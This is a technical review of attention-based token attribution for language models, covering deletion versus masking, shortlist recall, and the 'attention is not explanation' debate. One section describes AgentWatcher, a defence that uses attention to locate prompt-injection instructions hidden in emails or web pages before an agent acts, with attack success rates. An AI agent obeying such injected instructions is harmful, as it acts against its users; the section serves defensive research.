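In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) found that deleting pieces of text in pairs added little to deleting them one at a time. They delete single pieces of the question and of the model's reasoning, then rank the pieces by fitting a linear model to the changes in log-probability. To score the ranking, they delete up to 20% of the pieces, highest-ranked first, and take the area under the curve of log-probability drops. Adding deletions of an equal number of randomly chosen pairs raised this score only from 231.0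 to 232.4 on one model, with similarly small gains on the others. However, their linear model has no term for the joint effect of two pieces, so it cannot represent redundancy. Few random pairs are redundant anyway, whereas a shortlist is short enough to test every pair.

Step 6 uses random tokens as a baseline because a score is hard to interpret without one. Lan and colleagues scored how well each method ranked the words of the correct answer above the rest of a text, with 1 as a perfect score. Attention rollout got 0.147, compared with 0.113 for random scores. The random tokens should also resemble the candidates. Most tokens in a prompt are function words and punctuation, so a shortlist of names would beat a purely random sample even if attention had picked the wrong names.

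### Deleting, replacing and masking

Deleting a token requires only log-probabilities, not access to the model's internals. But it leaves broken sentences and moves every later token one position earlier. Deleting it from the text rather than from the token sequence may also split the neighbouring letters into different tokens.

Replacing a token keeps the prompt the same length. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that read images and text, replaces words in the question with a padding token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a mask token, for example in place of "green" in "He is a green hand", and describes this as a clean baseline without out-of-distribution artefacts (effects of input unlike the training data). That is doubtful for models trained to continue ordinary text, which rarely contains mask tokens. *Noiser*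 (2025) argues instead that even minor substitutions can push a text out of distribution and confound the attribution. Using a plausible word avoids the unusual token, but the result then depends on the word chosen.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) points out that results depend on whether tokens are masked or replaced, and that comparisons between methods should use identical perturbations. As a precaution, it makes sense to test the few most important candidates on a shortlist in two different ways.

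The third option is to leave the text alone and stop the model from attending to the token. Lan and colleagues chose this because it avoids shifting positions and splitting the text anew. Wei and colleagues give the formula for one head. If *U* is the set of hidden tokens, the head's output at position *i* becomes

$$o_i' = \sum_{j \notin U} \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - \sum_{m \in U} a_{im}}\, v_j$$

The division, called renormalisation, makes the remaining weights sum to 1 again. Softmax would have produced the same weights without the hidden tokens, provided the query and the other keys stayed the same.

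Hiding a token also changes a head's output through renormalisation, which raises the weights of the remaining tokens. In the earlier example of "The cat sat", the weights were 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245, and the head's output was (1.145, 0.910). Hiding "cat" raises the weight of "The" to 0.090/0.335, or 0.27, and that of "sat" to 0.73. The output becomes (3.42, 0.73). The first number triples, even though "cat" had contributed nothing to it, because both remaining weights tripled. The effect can be much larger with an attention sink. If the sink holds 90% of a head's weight, hiding it multiplies all the other weights by ten, so the output may change a lot even if the sink contributed nothing to it.

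The formula also leaves the other tokens' keys and values as they were, although they may already contain information from the hidden token. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they neglect these second-order effects. They tried the formula as a shortcut, hiding each piece in a single layer and passing the result almost directly to the output, which avoids a full pass per piece. On primary-school mathematics problems, the resulting rankings did far worse than those from real deletion:

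| Model | Deletion | One-layer masking |
|---|---|---|
| DS-Llama-8B | 231 | 107 |
| DS-Qwen-14B | 217 | 87 |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | 139 | 66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 167 | 58 |

The scores are the areas described above, so higher is better. The metric works by deleting pieces, which favours a ranking made by deletion, but this bias is unlikely to explain a gap of more than half.

Masking in every layer works much better. When Zhu and colleagues blocked attention from the response to the four template tokens in all heads and renormalised, they removed 89% of the difference between the two modes, while deleting the tokens removed 93%. This was an easy case, because the four tokens are at the end of the prompt, so no other prompt token can have copied from them. Masking a token near the beginning requires blocking attention from all later positions, as Lan and colleagues do, not just from the response.

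### Why a missed token is worse than a false candidate

Two numbers describe a shortlist. Recall is the share of the influential tokens that are on it, and precision is the share of its tokens that are influential:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|\text{shortlist} \cap \text{influential}|}{|\text{influential}|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|\text{shortlist} \cap \text{influential}|}{|\text{shortlist}|}$$

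Suppose a prompt has five influential tokens, and attention ranks them 2nd, 3rd, 7th, 11th and 40th. A shortlist of the top 20 has a recall of 0.8 but a precision of only 0.2. Testing the 16 false candidates takes one pass each (more if we test pairs) and rules them out. The token ranked 40th is never tested, so we can't tell from the results that it is missing. Kramár and colleagues likewise note that when searching for important model components, false positives "are simply revealed during verification", whereas finding the false negatives would require testing everything.

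The order within the shortlist doesn't matter, since every token on it gets tested. Rank correlations like those of Abnar and Zuidema are therefore not quite the right measure here, because they also depend on the order of tokens that nobody will test. Kramár and colleagues instead count the passes needed to make the ranking and then work down it until the *K* most influential items have all been tested. In the example, finding all five takes 40 tests plus the passes needed for the ranking. Lengthening the shortlist from 20 to 40 tokens adds only 20 single deletions but 590 pairs, so it makes sense to test a long list singly and a shorter one in pairs.

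A longer list won't help with a token that the output barely attends to. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" in Gemma 3 12B, using cases where "not" had changed the answer. They replaced the information passing along single attention paths with information from the same question without "not". The direct path from "not" to the last prompt token, where the model forms its answer, had an effect of only 1.3%. Most of the influence first went to words like "the capital of" in early layers, then from those words to the last token in the middle layers. A shortlist based on the last token's attention could easily include "capital" and leave out "not". One can add negations to the list by hand, but only because this problem is already known.

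Testing a random sample of the tokens below the cut gives an estimate of how many influential tokens the shortlist missed. A shortlist of 20 from a 2,000-token prompt leaves out 1,980. If 2 out of 100 sampled tokens turn out to be influential, the best estimate is that the shortlist missed about 40. If none are, the 95% upper limit on the share of influential tokens is about 3%, so the shortlist could still have missed nearly 60. The sample shows whether the ranking has failed badly, but it has only a 5% chance of including any particular missed token.

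Ablating groups covers more ground. Twenty passes are enough to test all 1,980 tokens in groups of 99, and about seven rounds of halving lead from a suspicious group to a single token. *Tracing the Evidence* likewise splits the ranked tokens into at most 20 groups, to avoid one pass per token. Kramár and colleagues draw random subsets *S* of the components and estimate the effect of each component *i* from the difference between two averages:

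$$\hat\Delta_i = \text{mean effect of the subsets with } i \;-\; \text{mean effect of the subsets without } i$$

Every run counts towards the estimate for every component. The spread of the results gives an upper bound on the effect of any component outside the top of the ranking. The same calculation would work for prompt tokens if their effects roughly added up, but redundant tokens and tokens that push the output in opposite directions violate this assumption. Removing a large subset of tokens may also leave hardly any readable text.

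### AgentWatcher's attribution step

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses an attention shortlist to look for prompt injection, instructions that an attacker hides in an email or web page for an AI agent to read. When the agent is about to act, for example by sending money, AgentWatcher picks out the parts of the agent's input that may have led to the action. A second language model then reads only those parts and checks them for injected instructions.

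The attribution step takes a single forward pass over the user's task, the text the agent has read and the action. Each token in that text gets a score, which is the plain average of the attention it receives from the action's tokens, as in *AttnTrace*. Wang and colleagues found these scores noisy, with some words of a malicious instruction scoring low, so a list of the top 20 tokens might contain only fragments of the instruction.

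AgentWatcher uses attention sinks as markers for the text around them rather than dropping them. These sinks are delimiters such as full stops, which gather information about their segment and draw a lot of attention. AgentWatcher slides a 10-token window over the text and keeps the window with the highest average attention score, along with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it. It repeats this until it has three non-overlapping passages, 630 tokens in all. If the text is shorter than that, it keeps everything.

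Wang and colleagues compared this with other ways of choosing what the second model reads. The table averages their results over six datasets of long documents and two kinds of attack.

| What the second model reads | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| No defence | 48% |
| The whole text | 3.1% |
| Segments with the highest average attention | 6.2% |
| AgentWatcher's three passages | 1.7% |

The plain attention shortlist did worse than no shortlist. Wang and colleagues blame the fixed segments, which can cut an injected instruction in two and so reduce recall. The wide margins around each window fix this but lower precision, since most of the 630 tokens are harmless. The improvement over reading the whole text is small, and there was none on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, because almost no attacks succeeded either way. The results show that the passages usually contain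 the injection, which is what a shortlist is for, but not that they caused the action, because AgentWatcher never ablates anything.

### When the weights are out of reach

Companies that sell access to closed models don't provide the models' attention weights, so AgentWatcher uses Llama 3.1 8B as a stand-in, including for agents that run on GPT-4o or Gemini. Swapping in two Qwen models for this step made little difference, so injected instructions seem to attract attention in many models. But the stand-in's weights can't be used to find associations peculiar to the closed model. Showing that the candidates matter to the closed model requires ablating them on that model. If it doesn't return log-probabilities either, one has to generate new answers and compare them, which takes longer and adds random variation.

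Fast attention code such as FlashAttention makes it harder to get attention weights from open models. According to the forum thread *Help me understand output_attentions & Whisper's attention mechanism options*, Hugging Face's library, which many researchers use to run open models, returns the weights only with its slower "eager" code. For 2,000 tokens and 1,024 heads, the full attention tables hold 4.1 billion numbers, or about 8 gigabytes at two bytes each, and their size grows with the square of the prompt's length. Rollout and flow need the full tables, but the plain average needs only the rows for the output positions, which take up about 41 megabytes for a ten-token answer. Researchers can therefore run the fast code, save the queries and keys, and compute just those rows for the plain average.

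Some newer models have few attention weights to read. They replace most of their attention layers with linear attention or similar designs, which keep a running memory of fixed size and update it with each token. As *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains, the basic form of linear attention lacks the softmax step that divides each position's attention among all earlier tokens, so there are no attention shares to average. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), full attention remains in a quarter of the layers in three Qwen3.5 models, 7 of 27 layers in Kimi Linear, and 4 layers in the smallest Nemotron-H, which also has 24 layers of another design, Mamba-2.

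The remaining weights are also harder to interpret. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in such hybrids, linear attention builds the query and softmax attention does the lookup. The visible weights show which tokens the lookup drew on, but not which tokens shaped the query, so a shortlist may miss the latter just as it can miss "not". Masking is also incomplete, because a token hidden in the softmax layers stays in the running memory of the linear layers. Deletion and replacement still work, because they change the prompt before any layer processes it.

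## What did the first experiments against attention as explanation find?

By 2019, researchers often highlighted the words with the highest attention weights to explain a model's decision. Two studies that year tested this practice. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention with other measures of importance and looked for different attention patterns that would have led to the same output. Serrano and Smith erased the most attended items and counted how often the decision changed. Both teams concluded that attention weights are poor explanations. Their results can also be used to test the weaker claim that a highly attended word is more likely to matter than a random one.

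### Small models with one attention layer to test

Neither study tested anything like today's language models. They used small networks, each trained for a single task such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. An encoder turns each word into a vector $h_i$, an attention layer averages these vectors, and a classifier sees only the average:

$$c = \sum_i a_i h_i, \qquad \hat y = \text{classifier}(c)$$

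Each word has one attention weight, so there are no layers or heads to combine. (Some of Serrano and Smith's models have an earlier attention layer, but they tested only the last one.) No residual connection carries information past the attention layer. This should be an easy case for attention as an explanation, and Serrano and Smith describe their test as the lowest standard that attention might be expected to meet.

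The figures themselves don't carry over to language models. Serrano and Smith list multi-head attention and lower layers among the things they did not test. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) likewise notes that the debate has relied largely on encoder models doing classification. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that simple averages of attention have also proved unreliable for language models.

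The models differed most in their encoders. Jain and Wallace mainly used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text word by word in both directions and keeps a running memory, so the vector for each word can contain information from the whole text. For contrast, they also used an encoder they call "average", which processes each word separately and leaves the averaging to the attention layer.

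### Attention compared with gradients and deletions

Jain and Wallace held that attention weights explain a prediction faithfully only if they agree with other measures of a word's importance and if different weights would lead to a different prediction.

For the first property, they used seven datasets for two-way classification, four for question answering, and one for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They measured each word's importance in two ways, by the gradient of the output with respect to the word, with the attention weights held fixed, and by the change in the output when they deleted the word, which they call leave-one-out.

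They then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a tau of 0.3 means they agree on 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The table shows the average tau between attention and each measure, with a range where the two or three classes had different averages.

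| Dataset | Gradient, BiLSTM | Deletion, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News (business or world) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Anaemia (hospital records) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN (questions about news articles) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
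| SNLI (pairs of sentences) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

With the BiLSTM, attention agreed only weakly with either measure. With the averaging encoder, the tau between attention and gradients was at least 0.65 on every dataset except CNN and SNLI. The averaging models classified texts about as well as the BiLSTMs but were much worse at answering questions.

Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, relays a later objection that low agreement in this kind of test counts against attention only if the other measure is nearly ideal. The objection is fair for gradients but weaker for deletion, because the effect of deleting a word is what a shortlist is supposed to predict.

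Like any rank correlation, tau also depends on the order of words ranked too low for anyone to test. The average text in 20 Newsgroups has 115 words, which form 6,555 pairs, and only 560 of those pairs include any of the five most influential words. Suppose attention put those five at the top in the right order and ranked the rest at random. Tau would then average 560/6,555, or about 0.09, which is within the range Jain and Wallace measured for deletion, so a tau that low could come from a perfect shortlist or a useless one.

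Jain and Wallace had already acknowledged that irrelevant words may add noise and lower tau, but they point out that the same noise should affect every comparison. Noise alone doesn't explain why gradients agreed with deletions better than attention did, by more than 0.2 on average, or why attention agreed with deletions much better when the encoder was the averaging one. They concede that attention might still agree well with the other measures on the top few words.

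There is some evidence that it did. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, made a similar comparison with gradients but used Pearson correlation, which depends on the size of the scores and so gives more weight to words with large ones. For ordinary LSTM models, they got 0.80 on IMDB, 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups, and 0.58 on the CNN dataset, where Jain and Wallace had found a tau of 0.20. But they got only 0.19 for recognising paraphrased questions. Neither study measured how many of the most influential words were among the most attended.

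### Shuffled and adversarial attention

To test the second property, Jain and Wallace kept the encoder's vectors as they were and changed only the attention weights. They first shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and took the median change in the output. They measured the change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities:

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y, \hat y') = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{k} |\hat y_k - \hat y'_k|$$

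Shuffling the attention weights often barely changed the output, even for texts in which one word had most of the attention. One exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records, where shuffling changed the output a lot when the model had found diabetes. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words are near-certain signs of the diagnosis, so the predicted probability drops when attention moves away from them.

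They then searched for adversarial attention, meaning a set of weights as different as possible from the original that leaves the output almost unchanged. In simplified form, the search looks for the weights $a'$ that

$$\text{maximise } \text{JSD}(a', a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}(\hat y', \hat y) \le \varepsilon$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the difference between two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and about 0.69, its maximum, if they have no overlap. The limit $\varepsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to the maximum.

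Jain and Wallace's main example is a film review that contains the words "what a waste of time". The model gave the review a score of 0.01, clearly negative, and put much of its attention on "waste". Their adversarial search found weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the score was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of 0.006. They argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the output, so a map of the attention weights is misleading. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation experiments convincing but objected that the adversarial search treats each attention weight as independent of the model that computes it.

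Some of the examples are also less surprising than they look. In one, the text is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. The original attention was on Sandra's "garden" and the adversarial attention was on John's. Both words are "garden", so it makes sense that the answer stayed the same.

For a shortlist, the more important limitation is that neither test removes a word. In the film review, "waste" was still in the text when attention moved to "was", and the BiLSTM may have carried the meaning of "waste" into the vectors of other words. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the effect of deleting "waste". It shows that the output doesn't depend on the weight "waste" receives, which undermines the weight as an explanation. A shortlist still works if influential words tend to have high weights, even if the weights don't cause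 the influence.

### Erasing the most attended item

Serrano and Smith set an item's attention weight to zero, renormalised the other weights and ran the classifier again. They left the words in the input, so, as with masking in a language model, the remaining vectors could still contain information from that item.

They trained 24 models, using six designs on each of four datasets. The datasets were Yahoo questions sorted into ten topics and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp sorted by rating. In half of the designs, the final attention layer covers all the words of the text. In the other half, an earlier layer summarises each sentence, and the final attention layer covers those summaries. Each arrangement was tried with a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder (each word's vector draws only on the two neighbours on either side) and no encoder.

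For each text, they erased the item with the highest attention weight and, separately, another item chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of texts for which each erasure changed the word-level models' decision.

| Dataset | Recurrent: top | Recurrent: random | Convolutional: top | Convolutional: random | No encoder: top | No encoder: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 9.3 | 0.6 | 7.2 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
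| IMDB | 14.6 | 0.2 | 17.5 | 0.5 | 27.9 | 0.6 |
| Amazon | 7.9 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 2.9 | 27.3 | 4.1 |
| Yelp | 8.3 | 0.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 | 15.5 | 2.7 |

In all 24 models, erasing the top item changed the decision more often than erasing a random one. In the recurrent word-level model for IMDB, it was about 70 times as likely to do so. This is good evidence that attention works as a filter, at least compared with picking items at random. The gap was smaller in the sentence-level models, where a random item is a whole sentence out of perhaps ten. With the recurrent encoder on Amazon, for example, the figures were 10.3% for the top item and 5.4% for the random one.

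But in the 16 models with an encoder, erasing the item with the highest attention weight left the decision unchanged for 82% to 95% of texts. This test gives little support for treating that item as the reason for the decision. It also means that the top candidate on a shortlist will often fail when tested alone.

A changed decision is also a demanding standard, because an item can clearly have influence, for example by lowering the probability of the predicted class from 0.95 to 0.60, without changing the decision. Serrano and Smith therefore also measured how far the whole output distribution moved. The top item nearly always moved it more than the random one did, and in most of the exceptions the two had nearly equal attention weights. However, the difference in effect was often close to zero even when the top item's weight was higher by 0.4. A large gap in attention is thus weak evidence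 of a large gap in influence, so weights that stand out are not a good reason to test only the first few candidates.

### Erasing items until the decision changes

To allow for redundant items, Serrano and Smith also erased items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. A better ranking should need fewer erasures. Finding the smallest set of items whose erasure changes the decision would have meant trying every combination, so they compared attention with three other rankings: a random order, the gradient with respect to each attention weight, and that gradient multiplied by the weight.

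The attention order often did better than the random order but clearly worse than the gradient order. In ten of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient order needed fewer erasures than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. Ordering by the product of gradient and attention was often slightly better still.

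The formula for the gradient suggests a reason. If *p* is the probability of the predicted class, its slope with respect to one attention weight is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial a_i} = \nabla_c\, p \cdot h_i$$

This depends on what the item's vector contributes to the decision, and is negative if the vector counts against that decision. An attention weight is never negative, so it doesn't show which way the item counts. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, give the example "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video", where a classifier put the most weight on "great", "too" and "bad". If the model calls this review positive, erasing "bad" should only make it more confident, so erasing words in order of attention wastes an erasure on "bad".

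Whether that counts as a mistake depends on the purpose. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that their test rewards only items that support the winning class. Someone who wants to know which words influenced the output in either direction would want "bad" on the shortlist.

Attention also did better at the top of the ranking than the overall result suggests. In 14 of the 24 models, erasing the first item in the gradient order changed fewer decisions than erasing the most attended item. The gradient's advantage must therefore come from texts that needed several erasures. Ranking by the product of attention and gradient gave the better first item in all 24 models. In the convolutional word-level model for Amazon, erasing that item changed 35.4% of decisions, compared with 8.1% for attention alone. Computing the product takes one backward pass, which is little compute compared with the ablations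 that follow.

Whichever ranking was used, many decisions changed only after many words had been erased. In the word-level models with a recurrent encoder, Serrano and Smith often had to erase a very large share of the words, including ones with tiny weights, before the decision changed. They argue that an explanation made up of hundreds of words would be of little use. Erasing a shortlist of 20 words would also be far too little to change such decisions, perhaps mainly because the vectors of the other words still carry information about the erased ones. Deleting the same 20 words from the text could have a much larger effect.

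### Why the encoder matters

The results of both studies depended heavily on the encoder. Decisions changed after far fewer erasures with a convolutional encoder than with a recurrent one, and after fewer still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention also ranked items about as well as the gradient did, or better.

Both studies favour the explanation that a recurrent encoder spreads information across the vectors for different words. Suppose "waste" is the only word that makes a review negative. Without an encoder, only the vector for "waste" contains that information, so the classifier can use it only if attention gives "waste" some weight. A BiLSTM can copy it into the vectors for "what", "of" and "time". The attention layer can then weight any of these vectors and get much the same result, but a heatmap will highlight whichever word is at the weighted position.

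Mohankumar and colleagues worked out why shuffling has so little effect in this case. Write each vector as the mean *m* of all the vectors plus a deviation $d_i$. Because the weights sum to 1,

$$\sum_i a_i h_i = \sum_i a_i (m + d_i) = m + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

The mean reaches the classifier whatever the weights are. Attention controls only the second term, which is small when the vectors are nearly alike. For example, weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on the vectors (10, 1), (10, 0) and (10, −1) give an output of (10, 0.7). Swapping the first and last weights gives (10, −0.7), which is almost the same vector.

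To measure how alike the vectors are, they used conicity, the average cosine between each vector and the mean:

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(h_i, m)$$

The measure is 1 if all the vectors point the same way. It was between 0.43 and 0.77 in ordinary LSTMs, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions.

They then trained LSTMs with a penalty on conicity, which reduced it by 71% to 93%, while accuracy stayed similar on most tasks. In these models, shuffling the attention changed the output significantly, and erasing items in order of attention changed decisions much sooner. This is better evidence than a comparison of different encoders because the basic design stayed the same. Still, the penalty also changes other things the model learns, so the similarity of the vectors may not be the only cause.

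The same experiment gives a rough idea of how good the shortlists would be. Mohankumar and colleagues trained a second network to pick a small set of words that still let the classifier make its prediction. On IMDB, these words made up 22% of the text and received 47% of an ordinary LSTM's attention, 2.2 times their share of the text. Across eight classification datasets, this ratio ranged from 1.3, for tweets about drug side effects, to 3.2. The penalty on conicity raised the ratio on six of the eight datasets, and on IMDB it rose from 2.2 to 4.5. Ordinary LSTMs also gave some of their attention to punctuation, which on Yelp made up 11% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the attention. The penalty reduced that to 3.1%.

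Transformers also mix information between positions, so in this respect they are closer to the recurrent encoder, where attention was a poor explanation, than to the averaging encoder.

### Tasks where the model needs its attention

The effect of shuffling attention depends on the task as well as the encoder. Vashishth and colleagues repeated the shuffling test on a wider range of tasks. When recurrent models classified single texts, such as film reviews and news articles, shuffling their attention lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 10.7 percentage points. On questions about CNN articles, it lowered accuracy by 54.8 points, from 63.4% to 8.6%. In translating image captions, it lowered a standard quality score from 31.3 to 1.6.

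They explain the difference by the role attention plays in each kind of model. In a question-answering model, the weights depend on the question, so the model uses them to find the relevant passage. Their single-text classifiers have no question, and each word's weight depends only on its own vector and a fixed learned vector. Such a model hardly needs attention. When Vashishth and colleagues trained classifiers with the same weight for every word, accuracy fell by only about half a point on average. Many of the early negative results therefore come from models that hardly needed the weights being tested.

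On the CNN questions, Jain and Wallace had found a tau of just 0.16 between attention and deletion. The two results are compatible if a few highly attended words matter a great deal and the order of the other several hundred is mostly noise. Results from Mohankumar and colleagues support this reading. In question answering, even their ordinary LSTMs changed their answer soon after the most attended items were removed, because those items were usually the words of the answer itself. This case favours using attention to make a shortlist, although someone looking for the answer in the text could have guessed the same candidates without the weights.

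Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled the attention weights in BERT and in a translation transformer. Performance fell substantially on all their tasks, including classifying single texts, so Jain and Wallace's finding that shuffling has little effect doesn't hold for attention in general. But a model can depend on its attention weights even if they don't correctly rank the input words by influence. Shuffling every weight in a layer disrupts the whole computation, so it can't show whether the most attended token is also the most influential one.

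## Does the existence of other attention patterns show that attention does not explain?

Jain and Wallace's search for adversarial attention belongs to a short argument:

1. For many texts, very different attention weights would have given almost the same output.
2. Attention weights explain an output only if very different weights would have given a different output.
3. So attention weights do not explain the output.

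The conclusion follows from the premises, but Wiegreffe and Pinter object to both premises in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argue that the model would not have produced the alternative weights, and that an explanation does not have to be the only one. Jain and Wallace had already acknowledged that their adversarial weights might be unlikely under the attention layer, and that a text may have several plausible explanations, though they would then want the model to highlight all of them.

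### Weights that a model could produce

An attention layer computes its weights from the text, using parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed this step and searched for new weights separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights to keep one number, the predicted probability, unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter find it unsurprising that a search with that much freedom succeeds. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, add that nobody would rely on such weights as an explanation, because the model never produces them.

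A fairer test needs a whole model that computes the different weights itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained such adversaries on four of the classification datasets. Each adversary has the same design as the original model and one set of parameters for all texts. Training minimises the following loss, summed over the texts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat y', \hat y) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(a' \,\|\, a)$$

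The first term keeps the adversary's output $\hat y'$ close to the original output $\hat y$. The second term rewards attention $a'$ that differs from the original attention $a$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Such models do exist. On IMDB, one adversary's attention had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.615 from the original, close to the maximum, while its outputs moved by only 0.022. Its F1 score was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Changing the attention without hurting performance was harder for diabetes detection, where a divergence of 0.646 came with a drop in F1 from 0.775 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can be manipulated, but that the text-by-text search considerably exaggerates how easily.

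Different attention also means little if the model hardly needs attention. To check this, they trained models that give every word the same weight:

| Dataset | F1, learned attention | F1, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

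They dropped the last two datasets from the dispute, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", but kept SST as a borderline case.

Attention also varies between ordinary training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values of the parameters. Attention stayed much the same on SST but varied a lot on hospital records without diabetes, which makes the very different weights Jain and Wallace found for those records less impressive. Attention probably varied there because such records have no particular word for the model to attend to. If so, an attention ranking may be close to arbitrary whenever an output depends on something being absent from the prompt.

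The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form, at least for classifying single texts. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, tried to train adversaries for question answering and for comparing pairs of sentences, but could not get them to attend differently. This fits Vashishth and colleagues' finding that models depend more on attention in tasks with two texts. But the failure of one training method doesn't show that no such adversary exists.

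Dangal and Shakya ran a related test on small language models. They added a constant to the attention scores of function words and punctuation before the softmax, in every layer and head. Attention to those tokens rose by 16% to 24%, but behaviour didn't change in GPT-2 or Llama 3.2 1B. In OPT-1.3B, gains at some distances cancelled losses at others. Replacing the prepositions in OPT's input with line breaks hurt its predictions more than replacing as many content words did, at 16 of the 21 distances tested. The prepositions therefore mattered to OPT, but extra attention to them brought no overall benefit. The evidence is incomplete because they confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back and looked for its effects at 40 to 90.

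### Whether learned weights are better than their rivals

If the adversary's weights are as good an explanation as the original ones, they should be equally informative about the text. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested this with a much simpler model, which processes each word separately and then takes a weighted average of the results. They fixed those weights in advance and trained the rest of the model. The table gives the F1 scores.

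| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the original LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. With the adversary's weights, it did worse than with equal weights on SST and IMDB, even though the IMDB adversary was as accurate as the original LSTM. Anaemia was an exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to a few highly predictive words in the records and a large majority of positive cases, which together left the adversary's attention closer to the original.

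This is the best evidence in the dispute for using attention as a filter. The simple model can't move information between words, so the LSTM's weights help it only if they are high on words that are informative by themselves (or if the weights carry some information about the surrounding context). This doesn't prove that those words influenced the LSTM, because a word can be informative about the right answer even if the LSTM didn't use it.

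Wen and colleagues seem at first to contradict the result for the adversary. They measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reveals about another, between the output and the vectors that the attention layer averages. They grouped the most attended vector from each text, then the second most attended, and so on, and checked whether the groups with less attention also had less mutual information with the output. The rankings by attention and by mutual information agreed almost perfectly in ordinary models of this type, and the correlation was only 0.02 to 0.09 lower in trained adversaries.

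Both results can hold if the adversary copies a word's meaning into a neighbouring vector and attends to that vector instead. Attention then still falls on an informative vector, as Wen and colleagues observed, but the word at that position doesn't help a model that processes each word separately. A shortlist depends on the input words, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only the vectors.

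### An explanation or the explanation

Under the second premise, an explanation must be the only one. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that people use attention scores as "an explanation; not the explanation". If someone came by train, a bus that would have arrived at the same time doesn't change how they travelled. Similarly, the model used the original weights, whatever other weights would have done.

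If a person would also have been on time by bus, taking the train doesn't explain why they were on time. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept a similar point for one kind of explanation. If an explanation only has to be a plausible account of a decision, they argue, the existence of a second account is no objection, and the right test is to ask people, which Jain and Wallace did not do. If it has to show how the input led to the output, they consider the demand that it be the only explanation well defined. In that case, if a model can reach the same prediction with very different attention, the weights don't explain why it made that prediction.

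The demand would also rule out much more than attention. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, applied it to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithm a network has learned. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, so it was small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every part of the network that might compute XOR alone. Many circuits reproduced the output perfectly, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations. Two different algorithms also perfectly passed a causal test, which required that changing a step of the algorithm have the same effect as changing the matching neurons.

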